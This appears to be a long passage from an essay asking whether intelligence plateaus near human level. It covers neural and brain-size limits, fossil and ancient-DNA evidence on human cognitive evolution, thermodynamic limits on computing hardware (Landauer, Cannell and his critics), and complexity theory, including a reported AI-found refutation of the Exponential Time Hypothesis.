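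Cochrane and colleagues argue more persuasively that large improvements would be hard. In the human brain, synapses and axons each account for about half the delay, so even infinitely fast axons would only double the overall speed. A tenfold gain would require faster axons, faster synapses, shorter electrical pulses and a better supply of energy, all at once. Evolution by small steps is unlikely to deliver that, and the researchers thought genetic engineers would find it extremely difficult too.

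Heat turned out to matter much less than they had expected. Blood carries it away. Larger brains must devote a larger share of their volume to blood vessels, but the brain's width could double three times before the vessels filled half its volume. They also assumed that the brain produces 50 watts of heat, more than three times the figure in later work.

### A measure without algorithms

The meaning of these percentages depends on how Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence. In their model, a brain is more intelligent if it compares its current situation with more memories per unit of time. They say the definition does not depend on whether the brain uses clever algorithms to choose a response.

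Counting comparisons per second leaves out how efficiently a brain uses them, which is a big omission. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million could take a million comparisons by reading every entry, but takes about 20 by repeatedly halving the list. The second method is 50,000 times more efficient, even at the same number of comparisons per second. The ceiling therefore limits how fast a brain can compare memories, not what it can work out, and a brain at the ceiling could still improve enormously by making better use of each comparison.

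A person who learns algebra can solve problems they couldn't solve before, even though the length and thickness of their axons haven't changed much. This shows that performance can rise a lot while the quantity in the model stays about constant, although learned methods aren't the same as a better kind of mind.

The paper also repeats the myth that people use less than 10% of their mental capacity. If this were true, it would undermine the paper's conclusion, because a brain with over 90% of its capacity unused would not be near its limit.

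### Hofman's 3,500 cubic centimetres

In *Evolution of the human brain* (2014), the neuroscientist Michel Hofman reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He measured how the parts of the brain grow with its total size in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume, with an exponent of 0.985, but white matter grows faster, with an exponent of 1.241. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. In a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the human volume, it would make up about half.

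If these trends continue, the cortex and its connections take up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. The space left for everything else, such as the brain stem and the cerebellum, peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrinks to nothing at about 8,750. Hofman places maximum processing capacity at the same 3,500 cubic centimetres, because he expects larger brains to be worse at integrating what their neurons do. He puts modern humans at about two thirds of the maximum.

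The geometry seems reasonable, but the inference from it to intelligence is weak. Hofman's curve shows where the volume of the other brain regions would peak, but he has no measurement showing that cognitive ability peaks there too. Humans also have the largest brains of any living primate, so everything beyond about 1,400 cubic centimetres is extrapolation. Another calculation he cites, based on how tightly the cortex can fold before the folds cut off their own connections, gives a limit of 2,800 cubic centimetres, which is somewhat reassuring. Cochrane and his colleagues put their optimum at about the same size. None of the three estimates puts present-day human brains at the maximum size.

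All of this assumes that the basic plan of the brain stays the same. Hofman says so, and allows that evolution might produce new structures or more specialised regions. Evolution has already changed how the number of neurons scales with brain size. In most mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with twice the brain mass has only about 60% more neurons. Primate neurons hardly increase in size, so doubling the brain roughly doubles their number. According to Scientific American, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain. An estimate of the ceiling based on rodents alone would have been far too low.

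Laughlin told the magazine that he doubted brain function had a hard limit like the speed of light, and expected diminishing returns instead. "Diminishing returns" also describes both models better than "ceiling" does. They give good reason to think that simply enlarging a human brain would bring modest gains, but they leave open how much better a brain of the same size could be.

### What would explain a pause?

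Broderick's historical claim needs a different kind of evidence. If human brains did stop improving, there are at least three possible reasons. They may have reached a structural ceiling. The energy brains use, the difficulty of delivering large-headed babies and the length of childhood may have outweighed the benefits of further improvement. Or selection may have been weak, because cleverer people didn't leave many more descendants than others.

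These explanations lead to different predictions. If human intelligence is near a ceiling, brain growth should slow and further selection should achieve little. If costs set the limit, brain size should settle at different levels in different ways of life, and sometimes fall. If selection was weak, people should still carry plenty of heritable variation in ability, and average ability should rise when selection favours it. More than one explanation could be true.

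### The fossil record

It isn't clear that brain size paused during Broderick's 100,000 years. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 studies of the fossils and found four phases:

- little change from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
- little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago
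- growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago

The second pause lasted about 800,000 years, eight times as long as Broderick's, and then growth resumed. Anyone who had applied his reasoning at the end of that pause would have been wrong. A 2026 review, *Through Time and Across Traits*, describes brain volume as the best-resolved of the three kinds of evidence it compares, and relies on Gingerich's series of 233 specimens. However, Gingerich grouped the fossils into 100,000-year periods, so the series can't show whether growth slowed within the most recent period.

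Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossils and allowed for differences in body size. They found that brains grew within each species over time and grew faster in later species, with Neanderthals showing the fastest increase. If brains were nearing a ceiling, we would expect roughly the opposite. Researchers still disagree about how smooth the growth was, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* finds that long periods without change were remarkably common. But this pattern gives little support to the ceiling explanation either, since a ceiling doesn't explain why growth started again.

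Human brains were also larger in the past. The same analysis gives a mean of 1,499 millilitres for *Homo sapiens* in the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Average brain volume then fell by about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*. Some Neanderthals of the last 100,000 years had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 millilitres. All these brains were well below the sizes that Cochrane and Hofman consider optimal, but they show that a working human brain can be larger than ours.

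The recent shrinkage makes it harder to treat brain size as a measure of ability, because people invented farming, writing and mathematics while their brains were getting smaller. Individual ability may have fallen while culture more than made up for it, or smaller brains may have become more efficient. Researchers can't tell from skulls which of these happened.

### Energy, birth and childhood

A large brain needs a lot of energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that the brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest and 60% of an infant's. They also cite an estimate that the energy supply limits neurons in the human cortex to firing less than once a second on average.

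Hofman doubts that energy supply or birth limits brain size. He argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply more blood, and that more of the brain's growth can happen after birth, as much of it already does in humans. These are good reasons to think a larger brain is possible, but they don't show that its benefits would outweigh the burden on a mother, who would still have to feed a child whose brain takes longer to grow.

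*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which such costs are central. Each simulated female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain can hold more skills, which help her obtain food, but each further skill adds less than the one before. The model tracks how these allocations evolve. It includes no limit on wiring or signal speed, yet it produces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, including our own.

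The model varies only two sets of conditions between its six species: how quickly extra skill stops helping, and how individuals divide their time between finding food alone, cooperating and competing. The best fit for modern humans is 60% solitary problems, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. For Neanderthals it is 80% solitary problems and 20% cooperation, and the model predicts larger brains for them because they can rely less on the skills of others. The model therefore offers an explanation of why a species with larger brains could exist alongside ours without being any closer to a structural limit.

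This shows that human brain size can be explained without a ceiling, but it is weak evidence that costs are the true explanation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles chose the time budgets to match adult brain and body sizes, and tuned five other values by hand to fit how children grow. A model with that many adjustable values should get the final sizes right. Its account of how those sizes evolved is less convincing. In the model, Neanderthal brains reach their full size much earlier than the fossils suggest, and the brains of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

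### Selection in ancient DNA

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence about the last 10,000 years. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants whose frequency had steadily risen or fallen, after allowing for migration and chance. To study traits that many genes influence, they used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect in people alive today.

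The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Migration between populations can look like selection, so Akbari and colleagues repeated the schooling analysis with effects estimated in East Asia, where the history of migration was different, and again with effects estimated by comparing members of the same family. The score rose in both analyses, though the evidence from families was much weaker.

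A smaller study, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, also found a rise in a score for general cognition, in 3,244 people from the same part of the world. But *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia, a related trait, over the past 15,000 years.

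A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a much smaller rise in ability. Common variants seem to account for about a fifth of the variation in test results. If a score captured all of that, its correlation with the results would be the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. The predicted rise in test performance would then be 0.45 × 0.74, or about a third of a standard deviation, which is five IQ points in 10,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the variants had the same effects in Bronze Age farmers as in people who go to school, which nobody can check.

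It is also unclear what selection was favouring. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants which raise these scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so the cognitive score may have risen partly as a side effect of changes in diet. The cause matters less for Broderick's argument than the fact that the score had room to rise, and did so during the period in which he thought human minds might have been stuck.

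The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection, although brain volume and years of schooling share some genetic causes. Together with the shrinking skulls, this suggests that the change had little to do with brain size, the quantity that Hofman and Cochrane both rely on most.

The pace of change fits the weak-selection explanation well. Breeders predict the effect of selection with the equation

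$$R = h^2 S$$

where *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next, *h*² is the heritability of the trait, and *S* is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, exceeds the average of their generation. Take a heritability of 0.6 and parents who are only a tenth of a standard deviation above average. The trait then rises by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in under 500 years. In the ancient DNA, the score rose by about 0.002 of its own standard deviations per generation. Selection on this scale is so feeble that 100,000 years without a superhuman would be unsurprising even if brains had no ceiling at all.

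Selection can also change direction. In Iceland, it has lowered the average genetic score for years of schooling over the last century. A trait that is mildly useful in one society and mildly harmful in the next could stay near the same level for a very long time.

### Variation that selection has not used

A heritability of 0.6 is at the low end of the usual estimates. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, cite a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 from studies of twins and siblings. High heritability means that much of the difference between people in the populations studied goes along with genetic differences, not that genes fix a person's ability. Selection would need those genetic differences to work on.

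Van den Berg and her or his colleagues searched for those differences in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

Many participants had never taken the reasoning test, so the team estimated their scores from 82 other variables, which brought the sample to more than 455,000 people. The estimates are imperfect and probably pick up some effects of social background. Including them raised the number of independent associations with common variants from 390 to 550, each with a tiny effect.

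The search also found 26 genes in which rare, damaging variants affect the scores. The variants lower scores in all 26, which is about what one would expect, since breaking a gene seldom improves anything. Some lower a carrier's score by between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full one. There isn't much room for improvement, because very few people carry any of these variants. For most of the genes, the team found fewer than 150 carriers among some 438,000 people.

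Suppose that all 550 common variants had equal effects and that the better version of each was as common as the worse one. Everybody has two copies of each, so the average person would have 550 favourable copies out of a possible 1,100, with a standard deviation of about 17. Somebody with all 1,100 would be 33 standard deviations above average on the score, and no such person has ever lived or is ever likely to by chance.

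This variation shows that selection still has genetic differences to act on, so the average human brain is not at a genetic limit. It does not predict how far human intelligence could rise, because researchers measure the variants' effects in people within the normal range, and some variants that raise test scores may be harmful in other ways.

Broderick's claim was about the greatest known minds, though, and there is much less evidence about them. Favourable variants might lift most people towards the top of the existing range and then stop helping. Geneticists could test whether each additional favourable variant raises intelligence less in people who already have unusually many of them. A sharp drop in the effect among these people would be the first good genetic evidence for his ceiling.

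## Whether the limits of neurons apply to computers

Even if geneticists found a ceiling on human brains, AI would stop at the same level only if whatever limits brains also limits computers. A limit that comes from cells wouldn't apply to computers. Computers would share the limit if thinking beyond the human level took an infeasible amount of computation, which is a question about search and complexity, or if brains were already close to the best that physics allows.

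The ceiling that Cochrane and colleagues calculated comes from the properties of cells, and they claimed it only for a "neuron-based system". An electrical signal in a wire travels at roughly half the speed of light, so it would cross their 100-metre, fully connected brain in under a microsecond, while a nerve signal would take ten seconds. A computer could be about 1,500 kilometres wide before its signals took as long to cross it as nerve signals take to cross a human head.

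Cochrane and colleagues therefore concluded the opposite of the no-spike scenario. They thought that the human brain had not evolved for many thousands of years while silicon improved exponentially, and they suggested that the next step in evolution might be to adopt silicon as the medium of intelligence.

### Neurons and chips compared

Most of the figures below come from Jacob Cannell. He argues in an online essay that the brain is close to the practical limits of computing, so his figures are unlikely to be biased against brains. His chip figures are for 2021 graphics processors.

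| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | about 150 million metres a second |
| Switching rate | up to about 1,000 a second | about 1 billion a second |
| Area of a part that can multiply two 8-bit numbers | about 10⁵ square nanometres (one synapse) | about 10⁸ square nanometres (10,000 transistors) |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 300 watts for one graphics processor |
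| Memory | about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes | 16 gigabytes on a 2026 graphics card, but owners can add more cards |
| Copying | impossible | exact |

Chips are about a million times faster than neurons, but synapses are better in some ways. A synapse stores a connection's strength and does the arithmetic in the same place, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch the number from memory first. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules of energy (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), and fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. So a computer made of parts a million times faster than neurons doesn't think a million times faster, because it uses much of that speed to move data.

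Copying is probably the biggest difference. People pass on what they know mainly through language, at about five words a second, or perhaps 50 bits. At that rate it would take more than 600,000 years to transmit the 10¹⁵ bits that Cannell thinks a brain's synapses store. A 40-gigabit network cable could carry that much in seven hours.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger working memory, the ability to move to better hardware, exact copying, and direct sharing of what each copy learns. All six grow as computers improve, and human brains can't keep pace. These advantages are a large part of why they doubt that AI, at least in collectives, will plateau near human level. The restriction to collectives matters because most of the six advantages increase the amount or speed of thinking, while Broderick's stall concerns its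 quality.

They also mention that high bandwidth could be a disadvantage. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little, which forces them to compress what they know into abstractions. A machine with plenty of bandwidth might never need to do this. But language models seem to have picked up many human abstractions from human text, so the disadvantage can't be total.

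### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physical limits are a more serious threat to the idea that machines can go far beyond brains, since they apply to silicon too. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made an early version of this objection in 2015, which was far too pessimistic. He argued that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill 2025) says that current hardware does about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second takes about 100 watts.

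The relevant law is Landauer's principle. A bit can be 0 or 1, and after someone erases it, it is in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the lost possibilities have to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat is

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

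$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 2.97 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Nobody knows how many it actually erases, so we can't say how close it comes to this limit. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) warned that assuming a number of operations and then working out their energy use "will give you any answer you want". Three ways of counting do give very different answers.

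| Assumption | Bits erased a second | Minimum power | 20 watts divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit for each neuron's pulse | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 70 billion |
| 10 bits for each FLOP, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts | 700,000 |
| 128 bits for each operation, at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 watts | 8 |

The first row is Sandberg's, with an error in his value of the limit corrected. The last row is the basis for the claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that the brain is only 1.26 times above its Landauer limit. That figure counts only the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) sets out the calculation, which treats each operation as high-precision arithmetic and uses a rate over 60 times the top of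 Carlsmith's plausible range. Neurons are far too noisy to need that precision, so the near-perfect efficiency comes mostly from the assumptions.

Measurements of real nerve cells, however, suggest that they use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. *Brain activity and cognition* reports, from work by Laughlin and his collaborators, that the blowfly's eye uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, or around 17 million times the limit. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

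### Cannell's argument

Cannell accepts that counting only erased bits would put the brain far from the limit. He thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a working computer must also be reliable and send signals along wires.

A bit that holds only the Landauer energy is useless, since heat is as likely as not to flip it. If a bit has energy *E*, the chance of an error is about

$$\alpha = e^{-E/k_B T}$$

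Errors occur a few per cent of the time at 0.1 electronvolts, but are extremely rare at 1 electronvolt, about 54 times the Landauer limit.

Cannell treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. Because that count varies randomly, each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles, and 8 bits requires 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications that he thinks the brain does each second need 0.1 to 1 watt.

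For wiring, he imagines a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit to the next at a cost of up to 1 electronvolt, or about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, which carries about 10 bits a second:

$$10^{18} \times 10 \times 10^{-19} = 1 \text{ watt}$$

The total is one or two watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10. He concludes that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size. He also thinks the brain is slow because energy use rises in proportion to speed. A brain of the same design running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts.

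What follows human-level AI depends heavily on how close brains are to the limit of hardware efficiency. If hardware can be a million times more efficient than brains, chips could improve another millionfold after matching them. If brains are already near the limit, chips that match them will have little room left to improve.

### The objections

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking the argument. Four critics won $150 each.

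One of them, who writes as DaemonicSigil, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics doesn't require any of the three extra uses of energy. A computer needs a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but it can in principle recover nearly all of it and lose only the Landauer minimum. Multiplication can be digital instead of analogue, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy is about 0.3 electronvolts instead of some 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

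Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, because nobody knows how to build practical machines that recover it. He agreed that he should always have said so. This is a big concession, because the claim now depends on what engineers can do, and that may improve.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, attacked the wiring estimate in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, but a wire could carry a signal reliably at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easier. The energy lost in a wire goes up with the square of the voltage, so they waste

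$$\left(\frac{500}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 500{,}000$$

times more than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch could recover much of this. Byrnes wasn't holding his breath, since these devices work only in theory or in laboratory demonstrations.

Another winner, spxtr, gave a counterexample in a comment quoted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. If 1 watt of signal enters a 100-metre coaxial cable, 0.094 watts comes out. The cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with the minimum of about 10 that Cannell claimed.

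Cannell responded that he regretted using the word "fundamental". He now described a trade-off in which a wire can be small, fast or efficient, but can't be the best at all three. A coaxial cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, so it doesn't refute this version of his claim. He also pointed out that axons and copper wires use similar amounts of energy, although evolution and engineers work with very different materials. Byrnes had already said it was a coincidence that Cannell's supposed minimum matched the losses in real chips, which is a related comparison.

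The critics seem to have won the argument about physics. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and thought the model of wires as rows of tiles was probably invalid.

Cannell's numbers are better, though, as a rough guide to the chips people know how to make. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives tens of *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* per bit as an ambitious but realistic target for future switches, and Cannell's 1 electronvolt is about 37 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*. Switching a transistor today takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 60 times his value, according to the figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of the current kind can become about 200 times more efficient, which is far less than a millionfold.

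### Efficiency and capability

Even if Cannell is entirely right about hardware, AI could still go far beyond people, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or get its energy from food. A machine with the brain's efficiency and a million times its computing power would use 20 megawatts. A gigawatt data centre that got 10¹³ FLOP from each joule could do 10²² FLOP a second, ten million times Carlsmith's figure for a brain.

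Those totals ignore memory, which is often the tighter constraint. Cannell estimated that holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics processors, but that they could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once, using a kilowatt or less per copy. A full kilowatt is 50 times the power a brain uses, but at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost $2.40 a day, which would hardly matter to an employer.

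Cannell doesn't predict a stall either. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post, he said he expected mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity in about 2048. He argued against a sudden jump, in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more efficient on the same chips within hours or days. His argument supports Vinge's soft takeoff over the hard takeoff, and both include a Spike.

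Efficient parts can also do a job inefficiently. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 250-watt computer that needs ten microseconds uses 0.0025 joules, or about 30 million times less, even if each of its operations wastes more energy than a synapse does. Sorting is an extreme case because people are bad at it, and evolution has had much longer to improve vision. But we can't determine from the physics of synapses whether scientific reasoning is more like vision or sorting.

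This arithmetic shows that a shortage of energy or efficient hardware wouldn't be what prevented computers from producing a better mind than a person's, though ten million brains' worth of computing might still not produce one.

### Limits that apply to any computer

Computers do have limits, and Genewein and colleagues list several. No signal can travel faster than light, so two parts of a machine that must exchange a signal within a nanosecond can't be more than 30 centimetres apart. A very large AI would therefore have to do most of its work locally, as the brain does.

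Energy sets another limit, though a distant one. Davidson and colleagues assume that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule for conventional computing, about three million times better than current chips. A 20-watt computer at that limit would do 600,000 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. They also think that AI's energy supply could grow about 300,000-fold using sunlight that reaches the Earth, and another billionfold if people captured the Sun's entire output. They call their work a rough research note, and AI's share of the world's electricity has grown since they wrote it, so somewhat less room for growth remains. Even if their efficiency limit is a thousand times too high, a 20-watt computer could still do 600 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's estimate for a brain.

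The ultimate limits are further away still. Bremermann's limit, the maximum speed of computation for a given mass, is about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain, is about 10⁴² bits for something with the mass and volume of a brain, while Cannell estimates that a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits.

The time that experiments take could become a limit much sooner. Cells grow, patients recover and economies respond at their own pace, and an AI that can't simulate them accurately enough has to wait. If waiting takes up a tenth of a research project, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster, and if it takes up half, only twice as fast. This could slow the Spike considerably in medicine and some other sciences. But it is a poor explanation for a stall at human level, because human scientists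 wait for the same experiments, and a better mind could learn more from each one.

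## Complexity theory and the claim that the search becomes intractable

Even a computer with ten million times the power of a brain might fail to find a better kind of mind. Broderick describes the difficulty as a "murky search space", a metaphor that can be made precise in two different ways. The computation needed to find each better design might grow so fast that no realistic increase in computing power could keep up. Or better designs might exist but be unreachable through small improvements to existing ones. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, bears mostly on the first possibility.

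### Polynomial and exponential cost

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. The table shows how long each kind of algorithm takes on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Size *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
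| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

If the computer becomes a million times faster, the first algorithm can handle problems 100 times as large in the same time, while the second can handle problems 20 units larger.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes the standard example, 3-SAT, as a puzzle about on/off switches. Each rule lists up to three switches and a position for each. A setting of all the switches obeys a rule if at least one of the listed switches is in its listed position, and the question is whether some setting obeys every rule. Checking one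 setting is easy, but 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for the belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed. The second, which he finds more compelling, is that finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every other problem in NP. He says that neither reason is a proof.

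NP-completeness is a claim about the worst case. The best general algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through *n* cities, take roughly 2ⁿ steps. For 85,900 cities, 2ⁿ has 25,859 digits. Yet in 2006 researchers used a program called Concorde to prove that they had the shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-making problem. The points had enough structure for the program to rule out almost all routes without checking them individually. But typical cases can also be hard, as random 3-SAT problems with about 4.26 clauses per variable tend to be.

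To show that the search for a better mind is intractable, someone would have to show that this particular search is hard, not just that it belongs to a large family of problems with some hard members. The search may not be in NP, since checking that one mind is wiser than another could take years of watching both work. In that respect it could be worse than 3-SAT, and even a proof that P equals NP might not make it easy.

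### What ten times the computing buys

Chess is a convenient example of a search that gets expensive quickly. Call the number of possible moves in each position the branching factor, *b*. A program that looks *d* levels ahead, counting each player's move as one level, has to examine about *N* = *b*ᵈ positions, so

$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

Ten times the computing therefore adds log 10 / log *b* levels to the search. In chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves, that is 0.65 of a level.

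Programs can search deeper by pruning, which means skipping moves that can't affect the final choice. If a program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the effective branching factor to about its square root, or 5.9, and ten times the computing adds 1.3 levels. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, three minutes of searching reaches about 7 levels without pruning and nearly 14 with perfect pruning. A machine a million times faster would add about 4 levels without pruning and 8 with perfect pruning.

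The returns diminish sharply, since each extra level takes several times as much computing as the one before, but they don't amount to a ceiling. If computing grows tenfold every year, depth rises by a fixed number of levels every year, as in Vinge's half-serious logarithmic law for software. Genewein and colleagues treat this as the slow case for AI in general, in which exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in capability. In the fast case, capability grows in proportion to computing. They think nobody can say yet which case is closer to the truth.

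The calculation also assumes that the program doesn't get any better at choosing where to look. If it learned to pick out the 3 moves worth considering from the 35, ten times the computing would add 2.1 levels, and Deep Blue could search about 22 levels in three minutes, though it would sometimes discard the best move. A program could also get better at judging positions. With perfect judgement it would need to look only one level ahead, at 35 positions, and pick the best.

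Strong human players rely on heuristics like these because they can't examine anything like 200 million positions a second. Recent game-playing programs learn such heuristics too. The returns to brute force are therefore a poor guide to what a better method could achieve. Broderick's argument depends on whether the heuristics for designing minds stop working at about human level, and complexity theory has no theorem on that.

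Heuristics based on the human brain might stop helping past human level, since researchers have no better mind to copy. But AI researchers also have a heuristic that doesn't depend on brains. They test ideas on small models and use scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating performance to computing, to predict how larger models will do. Genewein and colleagues report that these predictions have been very good over a limited range, although some simple scaling laws have broken down.

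### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theorists were recently surprised about the difficulty of 3-SAT, a well-known search problem. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables, or switches. Hundreds of results, perhaps thousands, depend on ETH. Most of them show that the known algorithm for some other problem is close to the best possible if ETH is true.

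ETH is false. In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm found by one of its models, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm can solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in a time that grows as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor. (The *O* hides a constant.) The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work.

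Genewein and colleagues called the two results "candidate" refutations, which is now too cautious. OpenAI's result comes with a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider reports checking that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had produced an elementary 18-page proof by 28 November. They had used ChatGPT extensively but came up with the main ideas themselves.

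Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm in plain terms. If a puzzle's 100 switches fell into two groups of 50, with no rule linking the groups, a computer could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the algorithm constructs a family of altered puzzles, one for each value of a number *T*. At *T* = 0 the puzzle is the original, and at certain other values it almost splits. The number of solutions is a polynomial in *T*, which a few values are enough to determine, so the algorithm can count solutions where the puzzle is easier and use those counts to work out the answer at *T* = 0.

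Their small example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". The dial gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule, and the count becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1, the second rule contains only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, giving a count of 3 × 1 = 3. The count follows a straight line with slope −2, so extending it back to *T* = 0 gives 5, the correct count for the original puzzle.

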